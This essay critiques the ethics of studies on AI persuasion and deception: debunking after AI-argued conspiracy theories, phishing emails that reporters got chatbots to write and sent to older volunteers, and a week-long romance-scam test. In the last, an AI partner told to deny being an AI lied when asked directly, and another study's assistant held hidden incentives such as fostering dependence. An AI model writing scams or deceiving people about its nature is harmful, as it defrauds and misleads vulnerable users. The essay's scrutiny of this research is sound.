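Later work on news and public affairs calls this problem the continued-influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* defines it as the influence that information still has on memory, reasoning and decisions after an explicit retraction. In a standard example, people read that arson caused a fire, then read a correction, but still reason as if it had been arson. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from several meta-analyses that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating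 them, and that it works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong, as the second chatbot did.

### Tests of debriefing after misinformation studies

*Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) found that fewer than 30% of papers on misinformation reported a debriefing, and almost none tested whether it worked. The few direct tests since then have produced conflicting results.

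Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, repeated two well-known misinformation studies, one on COVID-19 vaccines and one on elections, with 1,827 Americans. Some participants answered the questions before a standard debriefing and others after it. Before the debriefing, the vaccine misinformation raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless content. After the debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The 5.9-point difference is too uncertain to show whether the debriefing removed some of the effect, but either way people left more hesitant about vaccines than if they had never taken part. Standard debriefings worked better in another study, of 1,739 people, on trivial myths such as which way toilets flush.

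The team then designed a stricter debriefing. Right after the outcome questions, participants read a full fact-check and had to click a button confirming that they had seen false information for research purposes. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. When the researchers tested early debriefing alone, it worked for Democrats but not for the sample as a whole.

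An effect of two points out of seven is very large, and some of it may come from the button, because people are reluctant to contradict a sentence they have just affirmed. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether people sincerely changed their minds or for how long. A correction can also go further than the evidence. One version of the button required participants to affirm that there was no evidence that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory, although American intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether it did. Costello's team faced the same danger on a larger scale because its participants chose their own theories, some of which may be partly true. Researchers therefore need to let a correcting chatbot say that a claim is uncertain.

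In May 2020, Greene and Murphy showed readers of an Irish news website two invented stories about COVID-19 among four real ones. Afterwards, they showed each person the invented stories again, said that they had made them up, and gave the correct information. When 1,547 of these people returned a week later, they rated the invented stories' truth at 20.6 out of 100 on average, down from 28.9. They also found the corrected stories slightly less believable than invented stories that were new to them (18.9 against 22.1). The stories had no lasting harmful effect on what people planned to do about vaccines or a contact-tracing app.

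The paper's title, *Debriefing works*, fairly summarizes these averages, but results varied by story. One story claimed that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had previously worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing Facebook data. Immediately after the final debriefing, 22% of participants still said they believed it, compared with 7% for a story about a dangerous vaccine. The follow-up results include only 37% of the people who completed the first study, and those who came back may have been more conscientious, or less annoyed about the deception, than those who did not. Greene and Murphy also had no uncorrected group, because they were unwilling to let people leave with false information about a pandemic.

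The main difference between the two teams' debriefings was how specific they were. Greene and Murphy's debriefing named each false story and replaced it with the facts, as did the version that worked for Clayton and colleagues. The standard versions that failed were often vague. Politics probably mattered too, since Clayton and colleagues found that debriefings worked least well for partisan claims on which people already had strong views. Costello's participants were screened for not having strong views, so they were probably easier to correct than a random sample of the public. A team that gave the same false claims to committed believers might not see the same recovery.

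### How long a correction lasts

In two experiments on false headlines, people's belief dropped after a correction and then rose back towards its original level, but at the later measurement it was still lower than for uncorrected headlines. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* also found that the most lasting corrections stated both the false detail and the true one, and labelled which was which. Costello's correcting chatbot roughly followed this pattern by identifying each false claim before answering it, so its effect may fade more slowly than that of a correction that only gives the facts.

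Evidence on AI corrections is more limited. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 people, in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a debunking chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attacks. One to two months later, participants were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories in some analyses but not others. Participants had acquired their beliefs outside the study, not from a chatbot in the same session, so the results are only a rough guide to how long the effects of a debriefing last.

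Studies of false childhood memories provide a harder test, because a false memory feels like one's own experience. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, summarise one in which interviewers used heavy suggestion to convince people of events that never happened. By the third interview, 56% of participants reported a false memory. After the researchers explained how memories can come from photographs or family stories, the figure fell to 23%, but about 60% still believed the event had happened. A year later, after a full debriefing, about 25% still believed or remembered it. Greene and Ryan's own team tried to convince 123 people that they had been lost in a shopping centre as children, and reported success with an ordinary full debriefing over video call.

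In such studies, people sometimes keep a false memory after they stop believing it. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, 20 people watched doctored videos of themselves doing things they had not done. Debriefing returned their belief to normal, but its effect on their memories was less clear. Participants in the conspiracy experiments may similarly remember a vivid claim long after forgetting who made it and why it was wrong. Greene and Murphy looked for such a delayed effect on people's health plans and found none after a week. They also summarise an earlier study by Murphy and colleagues, which found that participants who returned after six months were less likely to remember a false story than newcomers who had never seen it. Those results are reassuring, but both involved a short news item, and ten rounds of argument tailored to one person's doubts may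 leave a stronger impression.

Costello's team could have answered much of this by asking participants the same questions again after a week and after two months. Follow-ups cost money and some participants drop out, but researchers can also use them to correct anyone whose belief has risen again.

### Why the university exempted the studies

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) deemed the studies exempt from ordinary ethics review. The researchers also state that the review board at MIT or Cornell approved each of the first three studies. Both statements can be true if the boards approved the studies by confirming that they were exempt.

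The exemption for benign behavioural interventions seems to fit these experiments best. Participants were adults who agreed in advance, typed their answers and finished in under half an hour. They had read a warning about false information, and anyone can find the same conspiracy theories online in a few minutes, with no debriefing afterwards. If every such study went to a full committee, members would have less time for experiments that could seriously hurt someone.

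But the exemption applies only if the researcher has no reason to expect significant lasting harm. In 2024, Costello and colleagues had reported that truthful conversations with AI can durably reduce conspiracy beliefs, so the team had to consider that false ones might also have a lasting effect. The study was therefore benign only if the correction worked, and before Study 1 nobody knew whether it would. A fuller review would have given someone outside the team a reason to examine the debriefing. By Study 2, the researchers had results from the first study, so the case for an exemption was much stronger.

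It is also doubtful that the consent warning met the exemption's condition on deception, which requires participants to agree beforehand to be kept unaware of a study's nature or purposes, or misled about them. The warning told participants that information might be false, but not that a chatbot would try as hard as it could to make them believe it. The debriefing page explained the study's purpose, which would have been less necessary if participants had already known it. A reviewer could reasonably accept the warning as close enough, but a more explicit sentence would have removed the doubt. Adding one would probably have done little harm to the study, since telling people about the AI's aim made no detectable difference in the earlier experiments on conspiracy beliefs.

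Another difficulty is that participants chose the subject, so a reviewer could not know beforehand whether the chatbot would argue about the moon landings or tell a cancer patient that drug companies suppress cures. The second could harm the patient before the correction, and the harm could last if the patient closed the browser without seeing it. The team already used a language model to check every description for doubt, and could have used the same model to screen out theories about medical treatment.

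On balance, the first study should have had an expedited review, in which one experienced board member would have read the debriefing and asked about dropouts and follow-up. The average fall of 5.8 points suggests that participants came to little harm, but a minority may still have left more convinced than they came, and a reviewer should ask about them.

### Letting anyone read the conversations

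The team put the conversations on a website where anyone can browse them, and archived its code, processed data and the exact instructions it gave the chatbots. This is far more open than Google DeepMind's release, which left out the conversations and the steering instructions.

Making the conversations available has scientific value because readers can check the language models' judgements about which participants were uncertain enough, whether the chatbot had tried to persuade them and how accurate its claims were. Readers can also see how the chatbot misled people with true statements, which an accuracy score does not measure.

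Participants' privacy is the more serious objection. People explaining why they half-believe something often mention their own lives, such as a relative's death after an operation or a job in the army. Someone who knows them may still recognize them after their names are removed. Whether the release was fair to them depends largely on whether the consent form said that strangers would read what they typed. The debriefing would have been a good time to ask for consent again, because by then participants knew the purpose of the conversation. Greene and Murphy similarly asked people after the debriefing to consent a second time to the use of their data.

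The website also holds a large collection of persuasive arguments for false claims, many of them tailored to a particular person's doubts. Because the team released the belief ratings too, someone might be able to identify the arguments that worked best. This adds little to what a determined propagandist can already do with a freely available model, although GPT-5.2, a newer model that the team tested, almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracies. A more likely problem is that ordinary visitors can read the chatbot's arguments without the debriefing that participants received. The researchers would not let participants post conspiracy content in public, yet they published the chatbot's version of it. These decisions are not flatly inconsistent, because an academic archive has far fewer readers than a social media feed, and most of them know what they are looking at. The team could make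 the decisions more consistent by showing the rebuttal next to every conversation in which the chatbot argued for a theory, and by giving the few transcripts with sensitive personal details only to researchers who ask for them.

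## The phishing test on 108 older volunteers

Costello's team could warn participants about false information without spoiling the experiment. Phishing means using fake messages to trick people into revealing sensitive information, and researchers who test it can warn participants less freely because they want to know whether people notice a scam on their own. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test in which 108 older Californians agreed to join a study about emails and then received scams written by AI. Twelve clicked on a link.

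### From the chatbot to the inbox

Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, and Simon Lermen, an independent AI safety researcher, ran the test with the news agency Reuters. Reporters got popular chatbots to write several dozen scam emails and picked the nine, from five chatbots, that seemed most likely to deceive older people. Heiding then sent each volunteer one to three of these emails over a few days.

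The volunteers were unpaid and came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. Harvard's ethics committee approved the study. Each email contained its own link, so the researchers could see which links people clicked. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the email was part of a study and asked a few questions. Several people later gave interviews.

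The test stopped at the click, and nobody took money or bank details from the volunteers. This limited the possible harm to embarrassment, worry and some loss of trust, but it also meant the researchers could not learn how many volunteers would have gone on to hand over money or bank details. Heiding and Lermen call the 12 people who clicked "compromised", which is too strong. Most frauds still require the victim to type in a card number or send money, and some of the 12 would have stopped before that.

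Lukins, Chitare and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Overrides Caution*, went further. They sent personalised scam emails to 41 people and counted how many entered personal information on a fake website. This is closer to the real harm, but it invites deceived people to type private details into a form. Researchers could reduce the danger by recording only that someone had pressed "submit" and discarding the rest.

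### Consent to "a behavioral study on emails"

The volunteers had agreed to take part in "a behavioral study on emails". That description was true, but it did not tell them that the emails would be fake, written by a chatbot, and selected for their power to deceive.

Leaving this out makes sense because someone who expects a phishing email this week will inspect every message, and the test will then measure how well people do when they are looking for scams. *Spot the Scam* (2026), a study of younger and older adults, found that its interventions made people more cautious about emails but no better at telling scams from real ones. A warning would probably have lowered the number of clicks in the same way, so the result would have looked reassuring even if participants were no better at recognizing scams.

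But some phishing studies can still produce useful results when participants are warned. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a test run within a German university's security training. The university insisted that all 7,741 employees be told about the exercise beforehand, though the briefing left out the exact dates. Employees still clicked on 10.0% of the emails that a language model had tailored to them, compared with about 4% of generic ones. The warning may have lowered both figures, but it cannot easily explain the gap between them because both groups received it.

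Heiding and Lermen had no comparison group and wanted to know the click rate itself, so they needed more secrecy than a different design would have required. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had already compared groups in a study of 101 people (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, 2026). In that study, 12% of the control group clicked, compared with 54% of both those who received fully AI-automated emails and those who received emails from human experts.

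Researchers can also avoid sending scams altogether. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Of these, 16.5% said they would or might comply. This method is much gentler than the email test because nobody receives a scam call, but it measures only what people predict about themselves. One of the older volunteers who clicked in the email test could not explain afterwards why he had done it, so he probably would not have predicted it.

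Even if the email test needed secrecy, the consent form could have said, as the *Belmont Report* suggests, that the researchers would not reveal some features of the study until the end. Cautious people could then have declined. The researchers could also have waited a few months between the consent form and the first email, so that fewer volunteers connected the two.

The rules at Brown University and BYU did not apply to Harvard, but they show how universities differ on how much a study may hide. Brown follows the *Belmont Report* closely and allows incomplete disclosure only in minimal-risk studies. The phishing test could plausibly qualify if its debriefing was adequate, since anyone with an email address receives real scams. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* is stricter and suggests that researchers should not deceive people about anything that could reasonably affect their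 decision to take part. Some of the volunteers would surely have refused to join a study designed to fool them. Read literally, BYU's guidance would prevent almost any realistic phishing test, so a committee would have to decide whether it covers only a study's risks or also its purpose.

### The 96 people who did not click

Immediate disclosure worked well for the people who clicked. They learned within seconds that they had lost nothing, just when advice about scams was most likely to interest them. In this respect, a phishing test is far easier on people than the week-long deception in one study of romance scams.

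Heiding and Lermen do not mention any debriefing for the other 96 people. They may have debriefed them and left this out of the paper. If there was no debriefing, some volunteers may still think an invented offer was real. Others may have recognised the scam and worried that criminals had their address. None would have known they had been in a deceptive study, so they could not have asked the researchers to delete their data.

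The omission also weakens the researchers' claim about benefits. They write that their approach ensured volunteers gained practical knowledge about online threats, and that several expressed appreciation. But only people who clicked saw the page. Those who ignored the emails may have been good at spotting scams, or they may not have checked their inbox that week.

Prompt disclosure can also distort the results. Each of the 12 clicks came from a different person, perhaps because the first click revealed what the study was about. Neighbours and club members also talk to one another, so one embarrassed volunteer could have alerted a dozen others. Sending each person a single email, all on the same day, would have avoided most of these problems.

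Czybik and colleagues combined both kinds of debriefing. Employees who clicked saw an explanation at once, and everyone received a message a week after the last phishing email. Doing the same for the 108 volunteers would have taken almost no effort. An unexpected email saying that earlier emails were fake looks rather like a scam itself, so the two seniors' organisations could have told the volunteers at a meeting or in a newsletter.

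### Whether to test older people at all

The researchers could have avoided some of these concerns by testing university students, as Heiding had done before, but older people lose a great deal of money to fraud. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures of nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses among Americans aged 60 and over in 2024, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Cracks Down On AI Scams Against Seniors* (2026) puts seniors' losses to scammers in 2025 at nearly $8 billion. The share involving AI is less clear. Americans of all ages reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the Senate Aging Committee (2026) attributes $893 million of that to AI-enabled scams, though victims often cannot tell who or what wrote a message.

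If ethics committees kept older people out of such studies, banks and email companies would have to base protections for older customers on how 20-year-olds behave. Excluding older people would spare a few volunteers some embarrassment, but the risk to millions of others would remain unmeasured.

The test studied fraud against older people, which is a reason to recruit them that the *Belmont Report* accepts. Heiding also had another reason, describing seniors in the funding request *AI scam research targeting seniors* as among the "most emotionally resonant demographics" for policymakers and the public. This does not make the recruitment unfair, since older people stand to gain from the attention. But this second reason concerns the audience for the results, so a committee should check that the scientific case for recruiting older people is strong enough without it.

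Including younger participants would have made the scientific case stronger, because the test shows only that some older people click on AI-written scams, not that they do so more than anyone else. Lukins and colleagues included both groups, and 90% of the 21 older participants entered their details, compared with 65% of the 20 younger ones. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

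Age alone is also a poor sign that someone cannot protect their own interests. The *Belmont Report* includes the very sick and people in institutions among its examples of vulnerable groups, but not older people as such. Treating a 71-year-old retired accountant as unable to consent would be disrespectful. The members of a computer club also probably know more about email than many younger adults.

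The same fact limits the findings, because people who have dementia or rarely leave home are less likely to join a computer club and may be much easier to defraud. Senator Mark Kelly's *Hearing Request to Aging Committee on AI and Chatbots* (2025) cites a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who believed a chatbot was a real person and died after setting out to meet it. Someone in his condition might not be able to give valid consent to a phishing test, so studies that rely on ordinary consent will miss some of the people at greatest risk.

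The *Belmont Report* recommends that when people cannot fully consent, researchers seek permission from someone who understands their situation, can watch the research and can withdraw them from it. In a phishing test, a son or daughter could see each email beforehand and stop the study if it caused distress. Even so, researchers should first learn what they can from bank records and interviews with families, because those methods do not require deceiving people who may not understand the debriefing.

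### The reporters' part in the study

Steve Stecklow, a Reuters journalist, helped recruit and interview the volunteers. Heiding and Lermen disclose this and state that neither side paid the other and that they had no contractual obligations to each other. Working with a news agency brought the study a large audience, but a reporter writing about the power of AI scams has a better story if people click. Reporters also chose the nine emails. Someone with no stake in the result could have drawn them at random from the several dozen, though the test would then have been a weaker measure of what a careful criminal could achieve.

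The interviews raise a question of confidentiality. Heiding and Lermen mention an 85-year-old retired physician who clicked, without naming him. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* names him and another volunteer, who appears in photographs, so anyone can connect the paper's anonymous example with a real person. Both men had agreed to be interviewed, and adults are entitled to tell a journalist what happened to them. But a criminal looking for targets could use the article, because it identifies both men as having fallen for a scam email and describes a real fraud that nearly succeeded against the physician.

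Agreeing to join a study does not mean agreeing to appear in the news. Heiding and Lermen write that they asked some of the 12 people for interviews, but they do not say how they explained the reporters' role. The safest approach would be to ask each person privately whether they want to speak to a reporter, give them a few days to decide, and pass on their name only if they say yes. An ethics committee can set conditions on how a research team shares participants' names, but US research rules exclude journalism, so the committee has little say over what a reporter publishes afterwards.

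The publicity had results. Kelly cited the Reuters investigation in a letter asking for a Senate hearing, which took place in July 2026. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters told the company that the chatbot had helped write a scam. However, Kelly's letter mentions only the finding that chatbots would write such emails, and Google was responding to an email that no volunteer received. Reporters could have obtained both findings without recruiting anyone.

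In a blog post, *Jailbreaking AI Models to Phish Elderly Victims*, the researchers defend the human test by arguing that few studies follow a harmful message from the chatbot to its recipient. This is a reasonable defense, because without such a test a company could reply that its chatbot's scam emails would fool nobody. The test answers that objection, but a dozen clicks are too few to support much else.

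### What 11% means

Twelve is 11% of the 108 volunteers and 4.5% of the 268 emails the researchers sent. Both figures are correct, but the 11% depends heavily on how many emails each person received, about 2.5 on average.

If every email had the same 4.5% chance of drawing a click from anyone, someone who received 2.5 emails would have about an 11% chance of clicking at least once, and someone who received ten would have about a 37% chance. The real increase would be slower, because some people click readily and others almost never do. But a team could still get a more alarming figure per person by sending more emails.

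Reuters reported the 11% alongside a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated scam emails. Proofpoint's figure is a rate per email, so it should be compared with the older volunteers' rate per email, which was similar at 4.5%. The volunteers also clicked about as often as the German university's staff did on generic phishing emails. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different messages, but they give no sign that the volunteers were unusually easy to fool.

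The 4.5% figure could be too high or too low. Heiding and Lermen think it may be too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study on emails and received several within days. Reuters points out that picking the most persuasive emails may have raised it. Some messages may also have gone unseen into spam folders, and Heiding and Lermen don't report how many were delivered. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, but only 89.5% arrived.

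The results for each chatbot are even less certain. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, the ranges of underlying click rates that fit the data reasonably well. The Wilson method works for small samples, including those in which nobody clicked.

| Chatbot | Clicks | Emails | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 8 | 91 | 8.8% | 4.5–16% |
| Grok | 3 | 83 | 3.6% | 1–10% |
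| Claude | 1 | 22 | 4.5% | 1–22% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0–9% |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 33 | 0% | 0–10% |

The emails in the table add up to 269, not 268. Someone may have counted one email twice or mistyped a total, but only a person with the original records could tell. The discrepancy changes none of the conclusions.

Heiding and Lermen write that Meta's models were the most successful at phishing. That is true of the raw counts, but the intervals for Meta AI and ChatGPT overlap, and an underlying rate of 7% would fit both. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. If the two chatbots' emails were equally persuasive, all eight clicks would still fall on Meta AI's emails about 8% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

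The test used only nine messages, so recruiting more volunteers would not have made the comparison between chatbots reliable. Each chatbot's figure reflects one or a few emails that reporters happened to choose, and different emails could have reversed the ranking. Reuters told its readers that the study was not designed to compare the chatbots.

Readers also cannot tell from these totals whether the 12 people were older than the rest, or whether most belonged to the same organisation. A table with each person's age, club and former job would show this, but it would identify people almost as surely as the news report did. The researchers could safely have given the number of clicks for each of the nine emails and for each organisation.

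### Printing a message that worked

Heiding and Lermen printed one of the scam emails that had deceived volunteers and the request that produced it. Readers can judge how convincing the email was and how little effort it took to obtain. This is useful because "AI-generated phishing" could mean anything from a crude template to a carefully researched personal letter.

Publishing the email's exact text probably poses little risk, because the message is short and a criminal could get a similar one from a chatbot in a minute. But the volunteers' clicks showed that this particular message works on older people, which a criminal would otherwise have to find out by trying it. The researchers could have described the email in general terms, with very little loss to readers, and sent the exact text to the company whose chatbot wrote it, as teams do with more dangerous attack material.

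## The week-long romance-scam study: concealing that a partner is a machine

In the phishing test, anyone who clicked learned within seconds that the email was fake. In a romance scam, the fraudster spends weeks building a friendship or love affair by text message before asking for money. To test whether an AI could build such a relationship, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a human and an AI instructed to deny being an AI. Some of the volunteers grew fond of the AI, and at the debriefing they learned that it was not a person.

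### Seven days with two partners

The volunteers came from the first author's university in India and its wider network. The researchers told them the study was about online communication and how people form relationships, and that they would be talking to two people. The volunteers texted each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other was a program that ran on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI and had an invented name, job and family. Both partners followed a seven-day plan, modelled on real scams, for winning trust through sympathy and shared confidences.

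On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a phone app. The apps were harmless, and the request stood in for a scammer's demand for money. In a survey afterward, participants reported trusting the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007). 46% of participants installed the app the AI recommended, and 18% installed the human partner's.

### How much 22 people can support

The trust result is fairly strong for such a small study. If people trusted the two kinds of partner equally, chance would produce a gap this large in only about seven studies in 1,000. Having every participant rate both partners helped, because a generally trusting person raised both scores. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the sense of connection. For reliability (whether the partner would keep a promise, for example), the researchers could not rule out chance, but with 22 people they could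 easily have missed a real difference.

The p-value cannot show whether the human partners were a fair comparison. The researchers do not say how many there were, and if there were only three or four, one dull conversationalist could have noticeably lowered the human scores. The partners were university employees with brief training rather than a scammer's months of practice, so the researchers expect that real scammers would do better. Although the AI won more trust than these employees, the study does not show that it would outperform professional scammers.

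The evidence on compliance is weaker. The percentages correspond to about ten people installing the AI's app and four installing the human's. The researchers call this difference significant but report no test of it. Since everyone received both requests, the usual test uses only the people who agreed to one and not the other. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That rises to 7% if one of the four refused the AI, and to 18% if nobody installed both.

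The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had brought up two days earlier. Some people may have preferred the productivity app. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have removed this doubt with no drawback. Both partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so people who installed an app may have done so because they trusted the university. So neither percentage is a good guide to how many people would do what a stranger asked.

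Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest, which they regard as unrelated to the study. But participants had little to do except talk to the two partners, so losing interest in the study is hard to distinguish from losing interest in the partners. If people who found the AI tedious were more likely to leave, the survey overstates the AI's appeal.

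### Whether the deception was justified

The ethics board approved the study as minimal-risk research. The researchers argued that people who message others online are often unsure who they are talking to, that telling participants about the AI would have ruined the experiment, and that no design without deception was feasible.

Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than people did only when participants saw it labelled as human. If everyone in the romance-scam study had known about the AI, the study would have measured something different.

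The comparison with everyday messaging is less convincing. Few strangers people meet online spend a week carrying out a plan to win their trust, and most who do are criminals. The US advisory committee would not have exempted the simulated dating app, which involved a single staged rejection, and a week of false friendship is surely no milder. The committee's advice did not bind this team, though.

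Participants had agreed that the researchers could not reveal everything in advance, so they knew that something was being withheld. The phishing study's consent form apparently gave its volunteers no such warning. But agreeing to incomplete disclosure is different from agreeing to be lied to in answer to a question. One participant, struck by how kind the replies were, asked whether the partner was using AI to write them. The AI claimed to be typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. The *Belmont Report*'s rule on direct questions arguably entitled the participant to the truth.

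The researchers could hardly have let the AI admit it was a machine. A real scammer would not have done so, and the results would have excluded the most suspicious participants. But they could have warned on the consent form that partners might not always tell the truth about themselves. People already expect this online, so the warning would have revealed little about the study.

### Protection during the week

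The researchers screened out people at risk of acute distress, kept the conversations platonic, and ended them after seven days, partly to limit emotional attachment. Software scanned messages in both directions for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. After a moderate alert, the team would have paused both chats and phoned the participant the same day to offer withdrawal from the study. After a severe alert, it would have ended the session and referred the person to campus counselling. Staff rehearsed a severe case before the study began, and the human partners had to report any discomfort they felt. The team recorded no distress events.

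None of the earlier cases describes monitoring this thorough. However, it looked for unhappy participants, so it could have missed people who were enjoying the chats while becoming too attached to their AI partner. One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive". The screening could also have admitted lonely people who were not in acute distress, and they would have been among the most likely to miss the AI afterwards. A short midweek survey about how much participants looked forward to the chats would have detected some of this attachment.

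Some of the study's rules weakened its protections. Participants had to keep their experience secret until everyone had finished. This kept them from spoiling the study for one another, but also from asking a friend about the new acquaintance, which is how many people come to suspect a scam. They could withdraw without penalty, but only those who completed all seven days and the survey qualified for the payment. The payment was modest, so it probably kept few people in the study, but paying by the day would have been fairer. The AI also tried to restart conversations that had gone quiet, and it is harder to quit a study when a friend keeps asking how you are than when it is only an online survey.

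The researchers list a ban on links in the chats among their safeguards, but the AI's request on the last day included a link. The app was safe, so this endangered nobody. The board may have agreed to an exception, in which case the researchers should have reported it.

Privacy was a further problem. The AI partner ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so participants' messages went to those companies. In the published summary of the instructions, the researchers told participants that they would log and anonymise the chats, but did not mention any outside company. The team was more careful when it tested the companies' safety filters, using invented conversations because it was not ethically allowed to send real scam dialogues to outside services. It could have told participants that outside services would process their messages and still concealed that one partner was an AI.

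### Losing a friend who did not exist

Participants learned the truth from two written messages in the final survey. The first explained that the research was about romance scams and that one of their two partners was an AI designed to build trust. Participants then guessed which partner was the AI, and 20 of the 22 guessed correctly before the second message gave the answer. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know an AI was involved. Some participants may also have had suspicions they didn't mention. Asking participants just before the first message how sure they were that both partners were human would have helped separate the two explanations.

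One participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". A debriefing can correct a false claim, as in the conspiracy-belief experiments, but it can't make up for the loss of a friend. Learning the truth may also embarrass people who confided in the AI or dismissed their own doubts about it.

The more successful the AI was, the more the debriefing was likely to hurt participants. In the survey, participants reported whether talking to each partner had made them feel less lonely. A high score counted towards the AI's success, but it also indicated how much the participant was about to lose. The researchers had these answers before they revealed anything, so they could have delayed the second half of the survey for a few hours and telephoned the people with the highest scores.

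The published debriefing omits information that participants needed. The researchers state that people could have their data deleted, but the message only promises confidentiality and gives a contact for questions. It does not explain that the app request stood in for a scammer's demand for money, which was probably the most useful thing a participant could have learned. It also describes the human partner only as a member of the research team, without disclosing that this person had followed a plan based on scams too. A participant who took comfort in having made one real friend was therefore still deceived.

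The ten people who left early would not have reached this part of the survey. Unless the team contacted them separately, they may still believe that the friendly stranger they abandoned was a person.

For most participants the harm was probably slight. The relationship lasted a week, and the comments that the researchers quote are more wistful than angry. But the monitoring covered the week of chats, and any distress about the debriefing would have come later. The sample was also small. Even if a follow-up had found that none of the 22 participants was badly upset, the true rate of serious distress could have been as high as one in eight.

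### Revealing a hidden strategy or incentive

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) concealed less in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* and took longer to reveal it. Their 22 participants chatted with an AI companion called Day over an average of 26 days. The consent form told them that Day was a chatbot that mimicked human behaviour. Day had instructions to present itself as human, and it denied being an AI when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, but she already knew that it was one. The researchers hid only Day's strategy, which was either to dig deeper into a subject or to keep changing the subject.

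Each participant then had a 40-minute interview with a researcher. They reread their own conversations, looked at anonymous extracts from other people's, and finally saw the profile the system had written of them and its goals for future conversations. After a full debriefing, they could withdraw their data or keep a copy. Reactions varied. One participant concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", while another said that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one.

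A researcher who is present can notice that someone is upset and stop, which isn't possible with a written survey. But Yun and colleagues chose the slow reveal mainly to record people's impressions before the truth changed them. Half an hour of hints could be crueller than plainly telling someone that the friend they thought they had made was a machine. A machine-written profile that dwells on a person's guilt and anxiety, shown as part of the reveal, may also be more upsetting than the deception. Participants had agreed that others might see their messages, and the researchers had advised them to talk as if in a coffee shop. But they did not know that other participants would read extracts during the interviews, and one had told Day about a mother's cancer.

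The romance study would benefit most from this method's live conversation and joint review of the chats, after the researcher had first stated the main fact. Yun and colleagues also had participants approve the sample conversations they published. Gressel and colleagues published screenshots of participants' chats, including an emotional exchange about grief, but mentioned only a general agreement to publish anonymised data.

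In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), the deception lasted for a single session. The researchers had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask an AI assistant for everyday advice. In most versions, the assistant had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful, such as making the person more dependent on AI, or well-meaning. People's beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points out of 100, in either direction. The researchers treated this as authorised deception, avoided dangerous subjects, and told participants at the end what the assistant's incentive had been.

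Those participants knew they were talking to a machine, so the debriefing gave them a reason to distrust some advice but did not make them lose someone they had thought was a person. Hidden incentives are therefore easier to disclose afterwards than a hidden identity, but they can still do harm. Participants could choose loneliness, with no one to talk to, as a topic. Someone who did and then learned that the assistant had been trying to increase their dependence might have needed more than the research team's contact details. Shen and colleagues did not check whether beliefs reverted after the debriefing or how long the changes lasted.

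### Interviews with scam workers and victims

For the same paper, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mostly in South-East Asia, and five victims. Of the workers, 115 had done low-level work, and most of these were trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to defraud others. The other 30 included managers, smugglers and money launderers. The interviews involved no deception, but a leak could have exposed an interviewee to revenge or arrest.

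The team found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and included only people it had confirmed were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. Interviewees spoke in their preferred language, often on a charity's secure premises or over a secure connection. The researchers took notes instead of making audio or video recordings, replaced or generalised identifying details, and kept the notes on encrypted or offline devices. Team members could take breaks, use university counselling or step back from the work without penalty.

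Each of these protections limited the evidence. The team interviewed only people who were safe and stable, which left out those still trapped in the compounds and perhaps those whom the experience had damaged most. That choice was plainly right, but the interviews may understate how bad conditions are. The team made no recordings, so the long quotations in the paper must come from notes, some of them taken through an interpreter, and their wording may not be exact. Recordings would have been more accurate, but anyone who stole one could have identified a survivor by voice.

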